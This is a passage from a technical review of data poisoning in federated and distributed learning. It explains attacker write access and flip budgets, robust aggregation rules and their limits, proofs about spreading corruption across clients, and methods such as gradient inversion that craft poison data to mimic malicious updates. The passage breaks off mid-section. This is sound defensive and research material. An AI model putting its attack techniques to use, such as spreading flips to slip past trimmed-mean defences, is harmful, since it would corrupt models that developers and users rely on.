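# Data poisoning in distributed and federated learning: how write access and flip budget shape an attack

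## Distributed training and what a poisoning attacker controls

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Any developer who gathers data from strangers runs this risk. In distributed training, the risk comes from the many parties who train one model together, each supplying data, or results computed from data, that often no one else inspects. In federated learning, the best-known variety, the data stay with their owners, who share only the results of local computation. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a critical review of research on poisoning, reports that Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

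An attacker rarely controls an entire distributed training system. It may reach a few contributors or many, and it may alter some or all of the examples it can reach. Two attackers can therefore corrupt the same number of examples while reaching different numbers of contributors. Whether this difference changes the harm matters in practice, because limiting how many contributors an attacker can reach is a different task from checking labels.

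### One round of training

A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is on a given example. The gradient of the loss is a list of the same length as θ, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

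With one server and n clients (a client is any party that holds training data and sends results to the server), a round has four steps. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, describe it this way:

1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to the clients.
2. Each client i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own examples, or on a random batch of them, and sends gᵢ back.
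3. The server averages what it receives: g = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.
4. The server takes a step, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

If every client follows the instructions, the procedure provably converges to a minimum of the average loss or, where the loss has a less regular shape, to a point where the gradient is zero. The server receives only the gradients, not the labels that produced them, so a wrong label on a client's machine is hard for the server to detect.

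### How federated learning differs

Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that conventional distributed training often runs inside a single organisation. In federated learning, the clients are only partly trusted, and they join and leave during training.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. The server picks a random fraction of the clients at the start of each round. Each chosen client usually takes several gradient steps on its own data, then sends an update (the change in the parameters after local training) rather than a single gradient. The server averages the updates, weighting each in proportion to the number of examples the client holds.

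*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) distinguishes cross-device learning, which can involve more than a million phones, from cross-silo learning, which may involve as few as two organisations but more often involves dozens or hundreds. Every client normally takes part in every round of cross-silo training, while only a small fraction takes part in each round of cross-device training. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the typical phone's contribution at 50 to 1,000 examples.

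Clients' data also differ in kind. One person may photograph mostly dogs and another mostly food, and one hospital may see older patients than another. Such data are called non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not drawn independently from one common distribution. Experimenters often imitate this by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α makes the mixes more lopsided. Theorists prefer to describe heterogeneity with a single number, ζ. Farhadkhani and colleagues require that the squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, averaged over the honest clients, stay below ζ² whatever the current model parameters. If all honest clients had the same data distribution, ζ would be zero.

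### What the attacker may write, and how much

The weakest kind of write access covers only labels. In a label flip, the attacker replaces an example's correct label with another allowed one and leaves the features (the image, the text, the sensor reading) alone. People who label a preset collection of images from a fixed list of classes have only this power. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of attacks and defences, distinguishes flips to a random class, flips to one chosen class, and an "inverse" flip that sends class l to class L − l − 1 when there are L classes numbered from zero.

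A more powerful attacker may alter whole samples, including their features. In their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call poisoning "dirty-label" when it introduces wrong labels and "clean-label" when it keeps the original labels and modifies the samples imperceptibly. Both are data poisoning, and in both the client still runs the training procedure faithfully on bad data.

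A Byzantine client is free of that last restriction and may send the server any list of numbers. The name comes from older work on faults in distributed computing, and much of the federated literature calls the same thing model poisoning. Data poisoning is a special case of it, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) observes, because altered data always result in an altered update. It is unclear whether altering data can produce every update that a Byzantine client could send. An attacker who only flips labels is limited to the updates that the existing examples produce under other labels.

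Two quantities determine how much of the training set an attacker corrupts. Write access, k, is the share of all training examples that the attacker can reach. The local flip budget, b, is the share of those examples that it may actually alter. Their product ρ = kb, the global corruption rate, is the share of the whole training set that is corrupted. This notation comes from El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. An attacker that can reach a fifth of the examples and flips a quarter of those has k = 20%, b = 25% and ρ = 5%.

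These three numbers don't specify how the reachable examples are distributed across clients. A write access of 10% might mean every example on a tenth of the clients, or a tenth of the examples on every client. Farhadkhani and colleagues distinguish the two in their model. The attacker can replace the entire dataset of f clients out of n, which gives the fully poisoned share f/n. On each remaining client, it can corrupt only a share q of the examples, called the partially poisoned share. The server may be given limits on f and q, but not a list of the affected clients or examples.

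### How long the attack lasts and what the attacker can read

A one-time attacker alters the data before training starts and has no access afterwards. The false labels stay on the client's machine and are used in training every time that client takes part. An attacker with continuing access can choose new corruptions in each round, based on the current state of the model. For this attacker, ρ limits the corrupted share of each round's data. The share of examples corrupted at some point during training can exceed ρ if the attacker can reach different examples in different rounds.

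How often a client takes part also limits an attacker. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a server choosing a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions is unlikely to pick the same phone twice. An attacker with a single phone may therefore get one chance to attack or none, while a malicious organisation in a cross-silo system gets a chance in every round.

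Attackers also differ in what they can read. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's parameters, while one with no-box access sees neither parameters nor outputs. An attacker may know only the data of the clients it controls or every client's data, and it may or may not know the formula the server uses to combine updates. Separate attackers may share what they know and coordinate their changes, but an attacker who runs many fake clients (a Sybil attack) doesn't need partners.

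Researchers disagree about which combinations of attack method and model knowledge deserve study. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats knowledge of the model as the normal case, because the server sends the model to the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, in effect, that someone who only feeds bad data to a phone never sees the model in training. To see it, an attacker would have to break into the device, and could then forge updates directly, with little reason to change labels. They consider only two combinations practical for attacks on overall accuracy: one-time data poisoning without knowledge of the model, and repeated model poisoning with full knowledge of it.

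The attacker that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study falls outside both, since it can write only labels but can read the parameters and gradients and choose its labels again each round. They chose this attacker to allow a fair comparison with earlier work on forged gradients. It is best understood more as a test of how much harm an expert attacker can do through labels alone than as a model of a likely attacker.

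### What the attacker wants

An availability attack, which surveys also call untargeted, aims to lower the model's overall accuracy until the service is poor or useless. The drop can be small. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy with clean training but reaches between 78% and 82% under attack. The operator has no clean run to compare with and may well assume the lower figure is the best obtainable.

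A targeted attack aims to cause errors on particular inputs or classes and tries to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an attacker might add a small visual mark to training images of green cars and label them as birds. The trained model then classifies green cars correctly unless the image contains the mark. The usual backdoor method therefore requires write access to both features and labels, whereas an attacker can mount availability or targeted attacks by flipping labels alone.

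The terms for these attacks are not settled. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) counts backdoors among the targeted attacks. Raj and colleagues put backdoors under a separate heading. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In presenting it, Vassilev uses the terms "availability breakdown" and "integrity violations", the second meaning that the model gives incorrect output. The goals also overlap. For example, an attack that spoils accuracy for everyone except a small group of users is hard to place under either heading.

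### Averaging, trimming and the median

The server combines clients' updates using a formula called the aggregation rule. The standard rule is plain averaging, and Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that it was the only one applications used in practice. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) stress in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a single client can push the average to any value. Suppose five clients report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one parameter, giving an average of 3. If the client that would have reported 3 turns Byzantine and sends 100, the average rises to 22.4. If it sends a million, the average exceeds 200,000.

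Robust aggregation rules limit that influence. The median takes the middle value after sorting, here 4. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 20%, it drops 1 and 100 and averages 2, 4 and 5 to get about 3.67. Sending a million instead of 100 would change neither result. Both results still differ from the honest answer of 3, so the attacker still has some effect. An update contains one number per parameter, perhaps millions in all, and the server applies the rule to each parameter separately, which is why the rules are called "coordinate-wise" median and trimmed mean.

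Robust rules can discard honest updates. The trimmed mean threw out an honest 1 along with the false 100, and it would also have dropped the 100 if it had come from an honest hospital with unusual patients. Dang and colleagues note that under strong heterogeneity, honest updates can already look like outliers, which makes malicious ones harder to pick out. Attackers can also make their updates harder to detect by keeping them close to the others.

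### Ten thousand flips, placed three ways

In a federation of 1,000 clients with 1,000 labelled examples each, an attacker flips 10,000 of the million labels, so ρ = 1%. The attacker can place these flips in at least three ways.

| | Clients affected | Flips in each | Write access k | Local flip budget b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 100% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 1% |

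Does only ρ matter, or does the split between k and b matter too?

Only ρ matters when the server uses plain averaging and every client takes part with one gradient step. Let δ be the average change that one flip makes to an example's gradient. In A, each of the ten affected clients sends a gradient that is off by δ. In B, a hundred clients are off by 0.1δ, and in C all thousand are off by 0.01δ. The server adds the gradients and divides by 1,000, so the error is 0.01δ in all three cases, regardless of how the flips are spread across clients.

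That result depends on δ being the same in all three placements, and an attacker who can choose has every reason to make it larger. In A it flips every label it can reach. In C it can look through a thousand examples on each client and flip the ten that do most damage. Broad access buys selection, provided the attacker knows enough about the model to select well. (An attacker that could reach only ten fixed labels on each client would produce the same pattern of flips as C with no choice at all, and its k would be 1%. Spread over clients and freedom to choose are different advantages, even though C combines them.)

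Partial participation also breaks the equality. If the server picks 100 of the 1,000 clients at random each round, about 35% of rounds in A contain no poisoned client, while some contain two or three. In C, the poisoned share is 1% in every round. The long-run average is the same in both, but in A the model may recover during the clean rounds.

The aggregation rule also matters. A server that trims 1% at each end discards the ten highest and ten lowest values for every parameter. If the ten clients in A stand out, trimming removes most of their influence. It does little against C, where every client has moved slightly, because a shift common to all the values also shifts the trimmed mean and the median. The attacker should therefore spread its flips thinly if ten fully poisoned clients would stand out. When honest clients differ widely among themselves, they may not. A client with a thousand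 false labels may then look no more unusual than an honest one with unusual data, and the server has no sound basis for discarding one and keeping the other.

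## Proofs about dividing a fixed amount of corruption between clients and samples

Under plain averaging, the three placements of 10,000 flips did equal harm as long as every flip moved the gradient by the same amount. Two theorems drop that condition and let the attacker choose its corrupted data freely. The first gives an amount of harm that an attacker can cause under any training procedure, which depends only on the product of clients reached and corruption per client. The second gives the smallest error that any defence can guarantee, which also depends on how the corruption is divided. The error added by a corrupted client depends on how much honest clients differ from one another, while the error added by thinly spread corruption depends on how much the examples within one client differ.

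### Attackers that control some clients, each of them partly

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) studies n clients that take turns sending labelled examples, which a fixed procedure then uses to produce a model. Before training starts, the attacker picks c of the clients. Each time one of them sends an example, the attacker may draw it from any distribution within total variation distance p of the honest one. With p = 10%, no event may be more than ten percentage points more likely under the attacker's distribution than under the honest one. The attacker can stay within this limit by leaving each example unchanged with probability 90% and otherwise choosing it freely.

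The paper calls this a (k, p)-poisoning attack, where k is the number of controlled clients and not the write access. Setting p = 1 gives complete control of a few clients, and setting c = n gives partial control of all of them. If every client supplies the same number of examples, c/n is the attacker's write access, p plays the part of the local flip budget, and p·c/n is the global corruption rate ρ. (The match is slightly loose, because p limits the chance of tampering with each example and not the final count.)

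The theorem concerns any "bad" property of the final model, such as misclassifying one particular image or having an error rate above 10%. Suppose honest training produces a model with that property with probability P. Then for any training procedure there is an attack that raises the probability to at least

P^(1 − p·c/n) − ε,

where the attacker can make ε as small as it likes by computing for longer. With P = 5% and a product of 0.1, the bound is 0.05^0.9, or about 6.7%. For the placements A, B and C, the exponent is 0.99 in every case, and 5% becomes 5.15%. Mahloujifar and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which an attacker with full control of half the clients raises a probability of 1% to 10%.

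The attack amplifies a failure that could already happen, multiplying its probability P by (1/P)^ρ. At ρ = 10%, a one-in-a-million failure becomes a four-in-a-million failure. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict proofs that certain robust methods learn well from partly poisoned data. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, states a stronger linear bound, P + ρ(1 − P). For P = 5% and ρ = 10%, this bound would give 14.5%, where the exponent gives 6.7%. The linear bound does not follow from the proof, and the published version claims only an increase of order ρ.

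### Why only the product enters

The attack is a form of rejection sampling. On its turn, the attacker simulates the rest of training, drawing the remaining examples as honest clients would. If the simulated model has the bad property, the attacker sends the first example from that simulation. If not, it discards the simulation and tries again. An honest client could have sent any example the attacker sends, and the labels are correct if the honest labels are.

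If the attacker could do this with every message, each complete sequence of examples that leads to the bad property would become exactly 1/P times as likely as in honest training (20 times, for P = 5%), and all other sequences would never occur. This factor of 1/P is the product of smaller factors, one for each message, so an attacker that controls only some messages gets only the factors for those messages.

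Now suppose the c clients are chosen at random and the attacker tampers with each of their messages with probability p. Each message is then attacked with probability ρ = p·c/n. Over these random choices, the factor by which the attack multiplies a bad sequence's probability has a geometric mean of (1/P)^ρ. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, so the total probability of the bad sequences rises, on average, to at least P·(1/P)^ρ = P^(1−ρ). At least one choice of c clients raises the total to at least this average, and the attacker picks that one.

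This argument depends on c and p only through the chance that a given message is attacked. The result is the same even though the attacked messages all come from the same few clients. Earlier proofs of this type required each message to be attacked independently, and removing that requirement was the main technical step.

The theorem is best read as a limit on what any defence can guarantee, because the attack is very demanding in practice. At P = 5%, the attacker initially needs about twenty simulated trainings to find an example worth sending. It must also be able to draw samples that resemble every client's data. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend that assumption by analogy with cryptography, where security definitions assume the attacker has anything that might leak. They add that the attacker doesn't need any honest client's actual data, only its effect on the shared model.

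### Equal guarantees, unequal harm

The theorem gives a level that the attacker can always reach, but against a particular training procedure the attacker may do much better with one division of corruption between clients and samples than with another.

If two clients each send one example, each example has a 10% chance of being of a rare kind, and the model fails only if both are rare, then it fails with probability P = 1%. With a product of 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the attacker can raise this to at least 10%. Full control of one client raises it to exactly 10%, because the other client must still send a rare example by chance. Half control of both (p = 0.5) lets the attacker raise each client's chance of sending a rare example from 10% to 60%, so the model fails 36% of the time.

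If the procedure's failure instead depends on the first client alone, P = 10% and the guarantee is about 32%. Full control of the first client makes failure certain, while half control of both gives a 60% chance of failure. An attacker does better by spreading corruption when failure requires many clients to go wrong together, and by concentrating it when failure depends on a few. Proving which division is worse in general requires an assumption about the honest data.

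### A price for clients and a price for samples

Farhadkhani and colleagues make such assumptions. For f fully poisoned clients out of n, with f below half, and a partially poisoned share q on each of the others, they prove that the best achievable error is of order

(f/n)·ζ²/μ + q·σ²/μ.

The error is how far the average loss on the honest data stays above its minimum, however long training lasts. "Of order" means the formula is correct up to a constant factor.

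Here ζ² bounds the heterogeneity between honest clients, and σ² bounds the variation within a client, which is the average squared distance between each example's gradient and the client's mean gradient.

The constant μ, from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, describes how steep the loss is. The inequality requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the excess loss. Poisoning leaves a persistent error in the server's gradient estimate, so training may stop making progress once the true gradient is about as small as that error. The smaller μ is, the farther from the minimum this can happen. Since μ divides both terms, it affects the size of the harm but not the choice between clients and samples.

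That choice depends on ζ² and σ². The table leaves out constant factors, sets σ² and μ to 1, and compares two ways of corrupting 5% of all examples.

| Honest data | 5% of clients fully poisoned | 5% of examples poisoned on every client |
|---|---|---|
| Clients differ strongly, ζ² = 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Clients differ mildly, ζ² = 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| One pool split at random, 1,000 examples each, ζ² ≈ 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

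In the last row, clients differ only because their examples were drawn at random. The variance of an average over 1,000 examples is about a thousandth of the variance of a single example, so ζ² is about σ²/1,000.

Splitting the corruption between the two placements never beats the better placement by more than a constant factor. For the first row, an even split gives 0.025 × 4 + 0.025 × 1 = 0.125, which lies between the values for the two pure placements.

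### Two worlds that look the same to the server

The proof that no algorithm can do better uses two situations that produce identical data but have different right answers.

Ten clients each hold one number x, and the model has a single parameter θ. A client's loss is ½(θ − x)², which has μ = 1. The server knows that at most two clients are poisoned. Eight clients report x = 0 and two report x = 2.

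In the first world, the two clients at 2 are poisoned. All the honest clients hold 0, so the best θ is 0. In the second world, the two clients at 2 are honest but unusual, and the attacker has poisoned two of the clients at 0. That leaves six honest clients at 0 and two at 2, so the best θ is their average, 0.5. The variance of the honest gradients is 0 in the first world and 0.75 in the second, so both worlds satisfy a limit of ζ² = 1.

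The server receives the same ten reports in both worlds, so it cannot distinguish them, even with more computation or a better aggregation rule. The best compromise is θ = 0.25, which leaves an excess loss of ½ × 0.25², about 0.031, in each world.

If the attacker may poison only one client instead of two, that client can sit further away, at x = 3, before the honest variance passes the limit. The two right answers are then 0 and 0.33, and the excess loss is about 0.014. This is a little under half of the excess loss with two poisoned clients, whereas halving the shift in θ would have cut it to a quarter. In general, f poisoned clients can sit at a distance of (ζ/μ)·√((n − f)/f), which separates the right answers by (ζ/μ)·√(f/(n − f)). Squaring the separation and multiplying by μ gives an error of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ.

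The same proof works for the samples term, with examples in place of clients. Suppose every client has the same ten examples, eight with x = 0 and two with x = 2, and the attacker can corrupt two examples on each client. The clients are identical, so ζ is zero, and σ takes its place in the same arithmetic. Adding another thousand clients wouldn't help, because each would send the server the same ambiguous data.

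This argument is now a standard way to prove this kind of limit. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) also constructs two problems with different minima for which a robust aggregation rule returns the same result, so any method must be wrong on at least one.

### Trimming inside each client and again at the server

Farhadkhani and colleagues show that the bound is achievable with an algorithm that applies the trimmed mean twice in every round. Each client computes a separate gradient for every example it holds, trims a share q of these at each end, and sends the average of the rest to the server. The server then trims the f highest and f lowest values among the clients' averages, averages what remains, and takes a step of length 1/L, where L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move.

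Trimming is needed at both the server and the clients. Trimming at the server does little against corruption that every client carries, so that corruption has to be removed at the clients, where the individual examples are visible. If the attacker controls a client's whole dataset, trimming inside that client removes only some of the poison. The guarantee holds even if the f clients are Byzantine and skip local trimming.

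The part of the error that comes from the starting point shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. What remains is at most

(λ′σ² + 3λλ′σ² + 3λζ²)/μ,

where λ = (6f/(n − 2f))·(1 + f/(n − 2f)), and λ′ is the same expression with q in place of f and 1 in place of n. For small shares, λ is about 6f/n and λ′ about 6q, so the bound has the same two terms as the lower limit, plus a smaller one for their interaction.

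Every client in this algorithm uses its entire dataset in each round. In practice, clients more often use random batches, whose gradients fluctuate. σ² also limits the size of those fluctuations, which is a separate effect. If some clients are fully poisoned and the others are clean, batch noise slows training, but Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that momentum (sending a running average of recent gradients) combined with trimming at the server makes the effect of this noise fade over the rounds. Corrupted examples, however, stay in the dataset from round to round, so averaging over time does not remove their effect.

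### How firmly the ranking holds

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that fully poisoned clients are the stronger threat in practice, because clients' data often differ widely and the term for thinly spread corruption doesn't contain ζ. This follows from the formula only if ζ² exceeds σ², meaning that data vary more between clients than within each one. Phones that each hold pictures of one subject might meet this condition, while hospitals with varied patients and somewhat different averages might not.

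The constants make the ranking even less clear. At a 5% share, the two-worlds argument shows that poisoned clients can force an error of about 0.007ζ²/μ, and spread corruption can force about 0.007σ²/μ. The algorithm guarantees an error of at most 1.06ζ²/μ against poisoned clients and 0.35σ²/μ against spread corruption. With these constants, poisoned clients are provably worse only when ζ² is more than about 50 times σ², and spread corruption only when σ² is more than about 160 times ζ². The random split in the table meets the second condition. Most real federations probably fall between the two thresholds, where the formula suggests which placement is worse but the proof doesn't establish it.

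The model also has no good way to describe placement B, in which the attacker flips a tenth of the labels on 100 of 1,000 clients. Setting q = 10% for every client or treating the 100 clients as fully poisoned would both put the corruption at 10%, when it is 1%.

The formula defines error as loss on the data that the attacker left alone. If the attacker overwrites every example of a rare disease, the honest data no longer include that disease, and a model that never learned to recognise it can still have zero error. An attacker free to choose which examples to replace could therefore do damage that the theorem's definition of error leaves out.

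The PL inequality is also a restriction. It allows some irregularly shaped losses but requires every point where the gradient is zero to be a global minimum, which need not hold for neural networks. Farhadkhani and colleagues believe their conclusions extend to other losses but do not prove it. They also consider only untargeted attacks, whereas a backdoor that affects one input in ten thousand hardly changes the average loss. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues is broader, because it covers any training procedure and its bad property can be an error on one chosen input.

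Only the upper limit on the error extends to weaker attackers. If clients and server trim as prescribed, it covers an attacker who can only flip labels, since a stronger attacker could do the same. The lower limit doesn't carry over, because in the ten-client case the attacker puts its data exactly where an honest outlier might be, and an attacker restricted to false labels may have no example that produces the required gradient. Experiments like those of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi are needed to find which division suits such an attacker best.

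### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

A fixed limit ζ² on the differences between clients, valid for all parameter values, is more demanding than it looks. It fails even for least-squares regression, where the gap between two clients' gradients can grow without end as the parameters move away from the solution. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, replace it with ζ² + h²‖g‖², where g is the average honest gradient and h² sets how fast the differences grow with it. (The paper writes G and B for ζ and h.)

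Under this condition the error from fully corrupted clients becomes of order κζ²/(μ(1 − κh²)). The squared distance between the aggregation rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, so a smaller κ means a better rule. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 when a tenth of the clients are corrupted. At that minimum, the error is twice as large at h² = 4 as at h = 0, and eight times as large at h² = 7. The guarantee disappears as h² approaches 8. Ruan and colleagues also prove a matching lower limit for rules with a given κ.

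This strengthens the case against concentrated corruption when clients differ a lot, since the harm from extra poisoned clients can grow faster than their number. The comparison is still incomplete because Ruan and colleagues treat each client as wholly honest or wholly corrupt. A similar condition on the examples inside a client might well increase the other term too.

Their experiments show that robust rules can do worse than plain averaging even when every client is honest. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, divided among 17 clients. When the clients' mixes of digits were very lopsided (α = 0.1), the robust rules did noticeably worse. When the mixes were similar across clients (α = 10) and training used momentum, the robust rules came close to plain averaging.

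Farhadkhani's and Ruan's results all concern how well training minimises the loss on the honest data, but a model also has to perform well on new examples. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study this through uniform stability, the most that the loss on any single input can change when one honest training example is replaced. A stable procedure can't depend heavily on the particular examples it was trained on, so its performance on new data stays close to its performance in training.

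Boudou and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and a rule that averages the n − f gradients in closest agreement, f poisoned clients add a term proportional to f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. Without an attack, the corresponding term is 1/(nm), where m is the number of examples per client. If 50 of 1,000 clients are poisoned and each client has 1,000 examples, the added term is about 50,000 times as large as the term without an attack.

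This happens because the rule has to choose which gradients to average. Suppose three clients have gradients of −1, 0 and 0.999, and an attacker has poisoned one of them so that changing a single honest example can reverse the model's update. The rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.999, and the model moves one way. If one honest example on the middle client is replaced so that the client's gradient drops to −0.001, the closest pair becomes −1 and −0.001, and the model moves the other way.

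These are worst cases, and 50,000 is the ratio between two bounds, not a forecast of lost accuracy. The analysis again covers only clients whose whole dataset is poisoned. Boudou and colleagues list partly poisoned datasets as future work, so we can't yet tell from their bounds whether spreading the same corruption over every client would do more or less damage on new data.

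## Changed labels, changed samples and arbitrary updates compared

The bounds in the previous section assume the attacker can put any data on the clients it controls. An attacker who can only flip labels on existing examples is much weaker, while a Byzantine client, which can send arbitrary updates, is stronger. For simple models, poisoned data are almost as powerful as forged updates if the attacker can supply as much as it wants. When clients' data differ strongly, plain averaging can withstand label flipping better than the aggregation rules designed to replace it.

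### What each power can produce

Softmax regression, a simple classifier with one list of weights per class, shows the differences exactly. It scores an image for each class by multiplying each pixel value by the matching weight and adding up the results, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If a is the list of pixel values and pₖ is the probability of class k, the gradient for class k's weights is (pₖ − 1)a when k is the image's label and pₖa when it isn't.

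When an attacker changes an image's label from 3 to 8, the gradient for class 3's weights rises by the image vector a, the gradient for class 8's weights falls by a, and the rest of the gradient stays the same. This change has length √2 times the length of a, whatever the state of the model. The attacker chooses the false class, but the rest of the change depends only on the image. Flipping a share b of a client's labels therefore moves that client's gradient by at most √2·b times the length of its longest image vector.

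An attacker that can also write the pixels chooses a itself. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, which still limits the length of the gradient. If the system accepts any numbers as inputs, that limit disappears, but one restriction remains. Because the probabilities sum to one, the gradients for the different classes always add up to zero. No dataset can produce an update that breaks this rule, while a Byzantine client can send one. The sets of possible updates are therefore nested:

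labels only ⊂ valid samples ⊂ any numerical inputs ⊂ any update.

Being able to send a larger set of updates doesn't necessarily make an attacker more dangerous. In softmax regression, updates computed from data sum to zero across the classes. An update that breaks this rule consists of one that data could have produced plus the same vector added to every class's weights. That vector shifts all the scores for an input equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities.

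*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes the three larger sets for neural networks. A 32 × 32 colour image gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to choose, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so most updates probably have no image that produces them.

Lu, Kamath and Yu found that an attacker who poisons data can make training end at some target parameters only if the poisoned share exceeds a threshold. The threshold arises because training can settle at the target only if the poisoned gradients cancel the clean ones there. If the clean gradient has length 1 at the target and no example can produce an opposing gradient longer than 9, the poison must make up at least 10% of the data. A Byzantine client faces no such threshold because it can send a longer update.

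### Data that imitate any update

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that in personalised federated learning, an attacker who can only poison data is almost as powerful as one who can send arbitrary updates. In these systems, each client keeps its own model wᵢ alongside the shared model w. Training minimises the clients' losses on their own data plus a penalty for each client, such as λ‖w − wᵢ‖², that grows with the distance between its model and the shared one. Each client sends the server the gradient of its penalty, 2λ(w − wᵢ), which pulls the shared model towards its own.

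The proof works backwards from the update the attacker wants to send. Suppose the model is a single number, λ is 1, and ten honest clients have so much data that their own models stay at 0. The attacker wants the shared model to settle at 5. At that point each honest client sends 10, so the attacker must send −100 to balance them. A client whose own model is 55 would send this update, since 2(5 − 55) = −100. The attacker therefore labels many ordinary examples as a model with parameter 55 would, and then follows the training procedure. Its own model ends up close to 55, so the update it honestly computes is close to the −100 it needs.

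The theorem covers any target. A Byzantine client can steer the shared model to it if and only if, for any margin of error, some dataset can steer the shared model to within that margin. The proof relies on these conditions:

- The clients' losses are convex, so that every minimum is a global one.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The forged updates converge to a limit, which excludes an attacker that keeps changing its behaviour.
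- A client that supplies enough data consistent with some model obtains a model close to it, whatever the other clients supply.

Farhadkhani and colleagues call the last condition local PAC* learning, after "probably approximately correct", a standard notion of successful learning. They prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy the condition.

The theorem does not limit how much data the attacker supplies, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker with a small flip budget can do. With 1,000 honest clients instead of ten, the attacker's own model would have to be at 5,005. In linear regression, a single example is enough, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of clients and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so basic outlier detection could catch it. The attacker can instead use examples of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with the square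 of the number of clients, while the amount of honest data grows only in proportion to the number of clients.

An attacker can still succeed with few examples in a small federation. In a test on MNIST, ten honest clients held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one (0 as 1, and so on, with 9 as 0). It succeeded with 2,000 examples. The attacker used randomly generated images rather than pictures of digits. It chose images near the boundary where its own model assigned the labels equal probability, because labels there give the most information about where the boundary lies. Some of the pixel values were outside the valid range. A version with valid pixels was equally effective but needed many more examples.

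Removing the square from the penalty stopped the gradient attack from which the researchers had derived this poison. With the penalty λ‖w − wᵢ‖, each client's pull has length at most λ however far away its model is, so one client can no longer outweigh ten.

The equivalence also means that known limits on defences against Byzantine clients apply to defences against poisoned data. If f of n clients are poisoned, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest clients' preferred models will be less than f/(n − f) times the greatest distance between any two of those preferred models. With 10 of 100 clients poisoned, this limit is one ninth of the greatest distance.

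Deep networks generally fail the fourth condition. Two networks with the same neurons in a different order compute the same function from different parameters, so no amount of data singles out one set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theorem still applies when training adjusts only the last layer, provided the attacker can create examples with any internal representation it needs. Boudou and colleagues add that the analysis covers only training without a robust aggregation rule.

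### Images made from malicious gradients

Bouaziz and colleagues therefore tested neural networks directly. Earlier studies usually let Byzantine clients adapt at every step but made poisoners prepare their data once, so the attackers differed both in how often they could adapt and in the kind of message they sent. Bouaziz and colleagues let both attackers adapt equally often, so only the kind of message differed.

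At each training step, their attacker knows the model's current parameters, the optimiser and the aggregation rule. It doesn't see the honest batch, but it estimates the honest gradients from other images from the same distribution. It then adds its own images, up to a fixed share of the batch.

To make these images, the attacker calculates a malicious gradient, then adjusts the pixels step by step, within their valid range, until the images produce a similar gradient. This technique, gradient inversion, comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct a client's training images from the gradients the client sends. Those gradients were computed from real images, so a match must exist, but a malicious gradient may not have one.

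In their main experiments, Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. They tried three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of training, and the orthogonal gradient is meant to stall it. "Little is Enough" shifts the average of the honest gradients by a multiple of each coordinate's standard deviation, so the result still looks plausible.

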